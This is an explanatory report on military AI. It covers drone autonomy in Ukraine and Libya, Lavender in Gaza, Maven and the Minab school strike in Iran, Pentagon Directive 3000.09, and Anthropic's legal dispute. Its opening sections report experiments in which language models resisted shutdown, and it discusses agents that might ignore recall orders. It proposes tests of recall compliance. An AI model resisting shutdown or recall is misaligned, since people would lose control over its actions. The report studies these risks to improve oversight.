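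Conflicting instructions explain most of the results, because small changes in wording changed the rates so much. A strong drive to survive should not disappear when someone adds a sentence. The effect of "never run again" is harder to explain this way, but the DeepMind result points in the opposite direction. A weak tendency towards self-preservation could exist without showing clearly in either set of tests.

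Thorstad argues that the evidence falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown when the result would be a catastrophe. Palisade's maths test was a single study of one task, and nobody would have been harmed in it. Most of the resistance that persisted after a clear instruction came from one of the thirteen models. He adds that a system may have other goals, such as respect for what people want, that outweigh any benefit from staying on.

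These are good reasons not to predict a disaster from a maths test, but they are less reassuring for an army, because military orders often conflict. In the earlier example, a recall after a ceasefire conflicted with an order to keep an air-defence site out of action until midnight. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, software that treated the recall as just another instruction to weigh against its task might continue the attack, even if it had no wish to survive.

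The two explanations call for different remedies. If conflicting instructions are the cause, the army can state clearly that a recall overrides all other instructions and test whether that works. If the system tends to preserve itself, such a rule might work in ordinary tests but fail when the system is under pressure. A switch that the software cannot interfere with would help in either case.

### How much applies to weapons

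Palisade's rates have almost no bearing on most armed drones, because the drones' vision and navigation software cannot compare an order with a goal and plan a way around the order.

The experiments are more relevant to software that helps run a battle. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. NDTV reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgment central to every targeting decision. According to the revised targeting doctrine described earlier, AI is also expected to initiate some actions in future.

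The relevant experiments for this network depend on what its agents are allowed to do. If they only summarise intelligence and suggest responses, the war games are the closest comparison. An agent that gives restrained advice in a slow exercise might recommend a strike when a deadline approaches, as GPT-5.2 did, and a tired officer might approve it. According to Futurism, Payne expects AI to influence nuclear decisions by shaping leaders' perceptions and their sense of how much time they have.

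The shutdown tests also matter for agents that can send orders to drones. Such an agent might decide where each drone flies and when it transmits, and it would have to obey recall orders and stay within a set boundary. If it disobeyed, people could lose control of the drones, even if the drones' own software were too simple to resist human control.

Military versions may also behave differently from the commercial models in these experiments. A developer could give a military agent fewer actions and train it thoroughly to obey recalls. But an army might want a model that does not refuse to plan attacks. The results for GPT-4-Base show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the training that makes it cautious.

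### A more informative test

A useful test would put the actual military software, with its real permissions and standing instructions, in charge of simulated drones. For example, an agent could direct twelve drones against an air-defence site and be recalled before achieving its objective in half the trials, and afterwards in the other half. If the agent resisted only the early recalls, the conflict with its task would be the likely cause. If it also resisted after achieving its objective, a tendency to keep running would be a more plausible explanation.

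The testers would need to record whether each recall reached the agent, since resistance and a broken link can look identical to the operator. They should count outright refusals, late responses and strikes outside the assigned area as failures, and vary the deadline, the wording of the orders and the quality of the link. People who did not write the agent's instructions should write the conflicting orders, because those who did would tend to test only the conflicts they had already thought of.

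Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent ignores fewer than one recall order in 1,000. They could run that many in simulation, but would have to repeat them after any update that might change the agent's behaviour. They could then run a smaller set of trials with real, unarmed drones to check whether the simulation had missed anything, and whether a separate cut-off still stops the drones when the agent does not cooperate.

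## What has been observed in war

Governments at war usually say that people still decide whom to attack. Some news reports suggest that machines already kill without anyone's permission. Recent wars in Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide evidence on both claims, but its quality varies because much of it comes from anonymous officials, manufacturers or one side in the fighting.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

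In the spring of 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed government drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar, who had been besieging Tripoli. Most claims about a first attack by an autonomous weapon go back to one paragraph in a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (United Nations, 2021). According to the panel, piloted drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

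The panel did not describe a case in which a drone had searched for its own target, although several news outlets took this passage to mean that a drone had killed people autonomously. The panel's account of the fighting lists piloted drones, autonomous weapons and other loitering munitions together, without saying which of them made any particular attack, and gives no date, place or victim for a strike by a Kargu-2. The sentence about programming describes what the weapon could do without a link, and a drone can also finish an attack without a link after an operator has chosen the target. The panel did call this a "fire, forget and find" capability, and "find" suggests that the drone could search for targets too.

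The panel gave little detail partly because it was monitoring an arms embargo. It listed the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation identified on 27 May 2020, a finding that depended on who had supplied the weapon rather than who had approved each strike. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though he had a commercial interest in saying so. A Kargu-2 may have attacked people autonomously in Libya, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

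### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

There is much better evidence from Ukraine, where both armies use terminal guidance. A typical attack works like this:

1. A pilot flies an explosive drone towards the front, watching its video, and sees a truck.
2. The pilot places a frame over the truck on the screen and confirms it as the target. The software stores what the truck looks like.
3. In each new video image, the software finds the patch that best matches the truck and steers to keep it in the centre.
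4. As the drone descends, a jammer near the truck drowns out the radio signal, or a hill blocks it.
5. The software continues the dive and the drone explodes. The pilot may have to wait for another drone's video to learn what it hit.

Without the software, the drone would probably miss or crash at the fourth step. Jamming is often strongest near the target, where the pilot most needs to make small corrections, so terminal guidance takes over from the pilot there. Fibre-optic cable, described earlier, is another solution to the same problem.

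Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gives the most widely cited hit rates in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She reports that manually controlled drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, while drones that navigate autonomously do so 70 to 80 percent of the time. If each attempt is independent, an army needs far fewer autonomously navigating drones to hit the same number of targets.

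| Hit rate | Drones used per hit, on average | Drones needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

These rates do not come from a controlled trial. Units may give the better drones to their better pilots or save them for easier targets, and manufacturers benefit from high figures. The report also describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent but not 10 percent. An improvement is believable because the software fixes a known cause of failure, but its size is uncertain.

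In early 2025, AI-guided drones made up only about 0.5 percent of Ukraine's drones, or roughly 10,000, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, which would have meant about a million.

A person chooses the target in each of these attacks, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition, but nobody can call off the strike after the link fails. CSIS reports that recognition software can now identify targets in combat at an average of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 kilometre in 36. If pilots use the extra range to hand over control earlier, they protect the drone from more of the jamming, but they also leave about three times as long for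 an ambulance to arrive beside the target before the drone hits.

### Drones that search for their own targets

A drone that looks for targets itself is a larger step, because no person has seen the object before the drone attacks it. In March 2025, Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported Bondar's view that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. An AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by Jack said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that drones could track objects, help with navigation, lock on to a target and guide themselves to it, but that no weapon was fully independent.

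Later reports describe drones with more autonomy. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, says that Ukraine and Russia are fielding drones that can increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. Its main example is the Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Once someone has pointed the drone at a target, it can hit that target even if heavy jamming cuts off contact with its pilot. This is advanced terminal guidance, because the drone does not search for the target itself.

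The strongest claim concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia was using it in the Sumy region and that it searches for and selects targets with AI. The service had examined the drone's parts, including a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. The computer makes the claim plausible, but it could instead be there for navigation, since the V2U reportedly finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

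Developers still find automatic target selection difficult. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that it captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (quoted in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). Bondar's CSIS report, however, says that AI software counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye. The two may be describing different software or different conditions at the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, although the country's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, expected far more autonomous warfare by 2027.

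Drones that miss half of all targets could still be useful to an army with plenty of them, since missing a hidden tank only wastes a drone. But a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank may kill a farmer, and the developers' figures give little indication of how often that happens. An army might accept many such errors in a district that all civilians have fled, so drones of this kind are most likely to appear first on open ground along the front.

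### Lavender in Gaza

Software can also choose targets that people then attack with ordinary weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and then looked for similar features in other people, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The officers said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

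The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and allowed staff to adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike and contributed only a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

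If the 90 percent figure were right for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been marked wrongly. Checking whether a target was a woman would catch few of these mistakes, because a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant would pass. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to independently examine each target to check that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own orders.

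Both sides accept that such a system existed and combined intelligence about individuals, but they disagree about how far officers relied on its output. Six insiders gave similar accounts, which is significant evidence, but readers cannot examine the records behind those accounts or know how typical the officers were. The army's reply describes the procedure it required, but the officer could have spent 20 seconds on each name despite that requirement.

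### Choosing targets in the Iran war

The use of AI in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is easier to establish because senior officials discussed it publicly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to these officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence in one program. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days.

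It is less clear what Claude, Anthropic's language model, does. Albergotti says that it scans and summarises documents for Maven. A New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may partly describe the same work, since a "point of interest" may become a target after a person has reviewed it.

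American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and some targets had been on lists for years, so this average does not measure how much attention each target received. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

### The Minab school strike

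On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Many people suspected AI almost immediately. Six days after the strike, before anyone had reported how the school became a target, Greatreporter's *U.S. School Massacre in Iran Raises Questions Over AI Warfare* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's software had been involved and compared the case with Gaza.

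Later reports traced the error to an old record. The United States had classified the site years earlier as part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances later divided the school from the base, and a playground and sports markings appeared. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites sources who told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before the strike.

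In March, officials working on the preliminary inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argued that software comparing old and new satellite images might have prevented the strike. But in September, Bloomberg reported that the full Pentagon investigation had listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the teams that protect civilians and over-reliance on AI among the causes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. No member of the civilian-protection teams had reviewed the site.

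These accounts are compatible. People using a bad database put the school on the list, and staff who trusted Maven to find such errors did not look for this one themselves. The reported finding is a criticism of how people used the software and does not establish that AI chose the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

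In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by striking the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This finding does not depend on what role AI played. The mission said that American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. The accounts of an outdated record do not mention this intelligence, but in either case someone should have checked the building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law requires.

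### How target lists weaken control

Neither Lavender nor Maven fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a person must decide to attack and a separate weapon carries out the strike. Yet both can weaken human control because they affect which targets an officer sees, in what order, and with which facts. An officer who can reject any proposal still cannot consider information the screen leaves out, such as the 2019 note about Minab.

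Military staff could use the planning time that Maven saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, warned in Albergotti's article of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". Volunteers in the automation-bias experiments also tended to rely too much on machine outputs.

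After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new functions have reportedly found some anomalies, so they may prevent another such strike. How much they help will depend on whether people also keep checking the intelligence.

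Suppose, with invented figures, that a target list contains ten outdated entries and careful officers find eight of them, leaving two. If the army adds software that independently finds 80 percent of outdated entries, an average of 0.4 would remain. But if the officers relax and find just two of the ten, an average of 1.6 would remain even with the software, which is little better than the two left without it. The result is worse if the officers and the software rely on the same database, because an error in it can mislead both.

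Maven's image recognition was also less accurate than human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved since. These figures also measure a different skill from the one needed at Minab, where the building was easy to see but the record of its use was wrong.

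### Do people still decide?

It is mostly true that people still decide on attacks in Ukraine and Iran, if deciding means approving them. Even Lavender's critics describe an officer giving approval in Gaza. But these approvals involved very different amounts of control. A Ukrainian pilot has usually seen the truck before marking it, but can't cancel the attack afterwards. The American planners could have removed the school from their list, but didn't know the facts that would have made them do so. The officer in Gaza with 20 seconds for each name reportedly had little power to reject it and little knowledge on which to base a decision.

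There is much less support for the opposite claim, that autonomous weapons have escaped human control. No public evidence from these four wars shows a weapon continuing an attack because its software resisted an order to stop. If a Kargu-2 or a V2U did find and attack a target on its own, it was probably doing what its users had launched it to do. They would have deliberately given up control over the choice of victim, and they would be responsible for that decision. The drone could still attack the wrong people with no one able to recall it.

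The cases also suggest that armies give up human control for ordinary military reasons, either because an enemy jams the link to the operator or because commanders want to attack more targets than their staff can study. Both pressures grow during heavy fighting, so an army's behavior in a quiet month does not reliably predict how it will act in an offensive.

### What wreckage and video can show

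Outside investigators trying to find out whether a person approved a strike usually have only weapon fragments, video and statements from the two sides. If they recover a crashed drone with a camera and a powerful computer, that equipment could have been used for navigation, terminal guidance or an independent search for targets. Which of these the drone could do may depend on a few lines of software or a setting the operator chose before launch, and the explosion often destroys the memory that stored them.

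Radio equipment is only a partial guide to whether a person controlled a drone. A drone with a receiver may have lost its link minutes before impact, while a pilot may have steered one without a receiver through a fibre-optic cable until it hit. Even if a drone had neither, a person may have chosen its target before launch, as with a missile that flies to stored coordinates.

Video is no easier to interpret. A box around a truck looks the same whether the pilot or the software drew it, and a commander who does not appear in the recording may have approved the strike by voice. If the picture cuts out as the drone nears its target, the cause could be jamming, a hill blocking the signal, or the explosion itself. Armies also choose which recordings to publish and seldom include their mistakes.

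Weapons analysts identified the missile from fragments at Minab as an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. This undermined the Trump administration's early attempt to blame Iranian forces. The physical evidence could not show how the school got onto the target list or who had reviewed it. Officials with access to the investigation provided that information.

The best evidence would be the army's own records of the software version, the drone's settings, every command with its time, and every change to the target list. These could show that an officer approved a target and how many seconds the entry was open, but not whether the officer thought about it. Armies have good reasons to keep such records secret, since an enemy could learn from them, but secrecy also protects armies from embarrassment. In October 2026, according to The Straits Times, Pentagon officials planned to withhold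 the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, while Congress considered bills to force its release.

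## United States rules and the dispute with AI companies

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It sets conditions that the Department must meet before it develops, fields or uses such weapons. Contrary to a common belief, it does not ban them or require a human in the loop. In 2026 the White House ordered another revision, a Senate committee proposed writing parts of the directive into law, and the AI company Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court after seeking stricter limits in its contract.

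### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so nobody has to approve each attack.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. This reasoning has some merit, since a sailor with a few seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate for as long as a staff planning to bomb a bridge. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken a standard with no fixed minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text.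 A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech, the site of a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The display must show trained operators what the weapon is doing, what they have to do themselves, and how to switch its functions on and off.

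The directive sets no maximum search time or area. The radar-hunting munition described earlier, which searches 25 square kilometres for half an hour, could comply. So could one that searches 2,500 square kilometres for a day, if the commander intended this and senior officials accepted the risk to civilians. The ICRC would forbid both if the search area contained a village.

The directive also accepts some mistakes. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

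### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's strongest safeguard is its requirement that senior officials approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Three officials conduct each review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Each time they must confirm seven points, including the legal review, the protection against tampering, and the plans for testing in the first review or the test results in the second.

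Several kinds of weapon can skip this review and go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that dives on a truck its pilot has marked | No | An operator selected the target |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
| The same gun protecting an uncrewed boat | No | The 2023 version added this exemption |
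| Automatic jammer that disrupts enemy radars without damaging them | No | Non-lethal, and aimed at equipment |
| Munition that searches for a radar and attacks it | Yes | It selects its own target, and not in defence |
| Gun that fires automatically at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only objects |

A drone with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode also needs the review, even if its users expect to rely mainly on the semi-autonomous mode. This rule could affect drones such as the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. Tan reports that an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so it depends on the Department's intentions as well as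 the software's abilities.

Commanders must get approval before they modify or use a weapon in a way that would require senior review. A unit that switched on an unapproved autonomous mode because of heavy jamming would break this rule, although the software might not stop it.

In another difficult case Tan describes, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The swarm counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks the original formation, but its status is unclear if it searches the area for individual tanks that may not have belonged to that formation.

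Tan thinks the natural reading of the directive is that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy any fully autonomous weapon for attack. He knows of no report to the contrary, but the Pentagon has not directly said that none is authorised. The directive would allow such a weapon if the officials approved it, and does not require them to announce their decision.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not let a waiver remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another clause still requires legal reviews. The directive covers only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement. It also excludes mines, as well as munitions that an operator steers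 by hand through a wire, which probably include many fibre-optic attack drones.

### Lost links and hijacking

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly restricted semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If such a weapon lost communications, it was not allowed to select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such clause.

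The change matters less than it seems to, because the 2012 rule was a condition for skipping senior review, and officials could have approved a drone that did not meet it. Under the 2023 version, a drone built to start searching for and attacking targets on its own when its link fails has an autonomous mode and needs the same senior approval. A Ukrainian-style drone that only finishes its dive on a truck would have been acceptable under either version, because the pilot chose the truck.

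Suppose officials approve the radar hunter with a limit of 30 minutes, and its link fails after five. It may keep searching for the remaining 25 because it is still within the commander's limits. After that it must break off or get new instructions, and without a link it can only break off. The directive therefore lets a drone continue its attack after losing contact, as in Colonel Hamilton's story, but only up to a limit people set beforehand.

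The 2012 version of the directive required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers an enemy who spoofs a drone's position without taking over its controls. Designers must include protection against tampering and cyber-attack, and testers must try the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. The directive leaves the technical details to other Pentagon standards.

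### Testing on paper and in practice

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, testers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, officials must confirm that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but an under secretary oversees how minimum reliability thresholds are set.

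The public rarely learns how closely military AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidance. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The GAO compared the projects with six principles for "responsible AI" from a 2021 memo. These principles are guidelines and not part of the directive.

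According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six of the ten officials surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

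The six officials who had identified risks may have been the more careful ones, since finding risks is part of their job. The three who did not know about monitoring are a greater concern, because without monitoring an operator may learn of a fault only after it has caused harm. But ten projects are too few to draw conclusions about the other 290.

In 2023, the division that helps teach Pentagon staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on clearer responsibilities for oversight, but had not carried them out by 22 October. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request also proposed cutting its office for operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves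 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, that office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had defended these priorities in January, arguing that moving too slowly endangered the United States more than "imperfect alignment". His argument is weaker for a weapon that nobody can recall, because a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it, though it may hold for a program that sorts supply requests.

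### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg described it in June. The document includes a passage about AI initiating actions while people monitor them. According to NDTV, it also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This passage comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it is a forecast, not permission to use a particular weapon. The same document warns commanders against relying too much on AI without human oversight and states that relying on AI exclusively raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

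The Pentagon responded that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This describes the present, so it does not contradict a doctrine about the future. But some defensive guns already select and fire at incoming missiles without human approval, so the statement is true only if their older software does not count as AI.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a new review every year after that. Tan wrote on 24 July that the update was still pending. No revised version appears to have become public since, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to American policy.

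The memorandum says little about what the new version should contain. The update must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition has no time limit, so it covers both an operator stopping a drone before it hits a bus and an engineer repairing the software the following week. The 2023 directive is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, which operators must be able to stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

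The update could also settle how the directive applies to AI agents that plan attacks. The directive currently excludes systems that are not weapons. Tan says it is unclear where such agents belong, even though the agents may come to influence which targets people choose and when they attack.

### The Senate committee's proposals

The directive is an internal policy, so the Department can revise it without a vote in Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of it into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which it finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives it more content. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons would have to:

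- let human operators supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The requirement for manual control could be the hardest to meet, since nobody can steer a radio-controlled drone once an enemy has jammed its link. The Pentagon might meet it by using fibre-optic cable, or might argue that a drone only needs a mechanism for manual control, even if that mechanism will often fail in battle. Without a test under jamming, a manufacturer could meet the requirement with manual controls that work only when the link isn't jammed.

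Records of how a weapon chose its target would help investigators, who now have to work from wreckage and video. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most useful addition, because public accident reports mostly cover cases that ended badly.

The bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban. It would probably not cover an AI adviser, even one that persuaded a president he had only ten minutes to act, because the president would still make the decision. Payne's war games suggest a deadline can make a model's advice much more aggressive.

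None of this had become law by October. That month, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described another part of the committee's draft, on a command for robotic weapons, as a Senate-only provision that might not be in the final bill. Negotiators can also weaken or drop the safeguards, because the House and Senate must agree on one text.

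### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would supply drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the last new command of this kind was U.S. Space Command in 2019.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to an initial level of readiness, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team must discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January. If Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth can delegate existing powers, according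 to the memo. Vincent writes that a new command needs authorisation in law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law, but that special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation.

The command's emphasis on rapid testing and fielding will strain the directive's reviews, though nothing announced about the command removes them. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. If the Pentagon fielded 30 types of autonomous drone and updated the software on each type every month, it would make 360 updates a year. If one in ten were substantial, officials would face 36 new cases a year, each needing approval both before development and before fielding. They would have to hire a large staff, delay the updates or classify fewer changes as substantial. A commander losing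 drones to a new Russian or Chinese jammer would press for the last option.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

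Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that people should make the final decision to use force. The experiments described earlier give some support to the argument about reliability, because small changes in wording or a new deadline changed what language models did. Better test results could rebut that argument, but the argument for human decisions could still apply to a model that never made mistakes.

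The phrase "all lawful purposes" does not exclude autonomous weapons, because the law of war does not ban them as a class and Directive 3000.09 allows them after senior review. The Pentagon could relax the directive without changing any law. A company that accepted the phrase would therefore be relying on the Pentagon's own policy to keep its model out of such weapons.

The negotiations failed. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. American forces nevertheless used Claude in the campaign against Iran.

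Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. It argued that the government had punished it for its opinions, misused a national-security law and avoided the normal procedure for cancelling a contract. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She saw no stated basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

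On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority noted that Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

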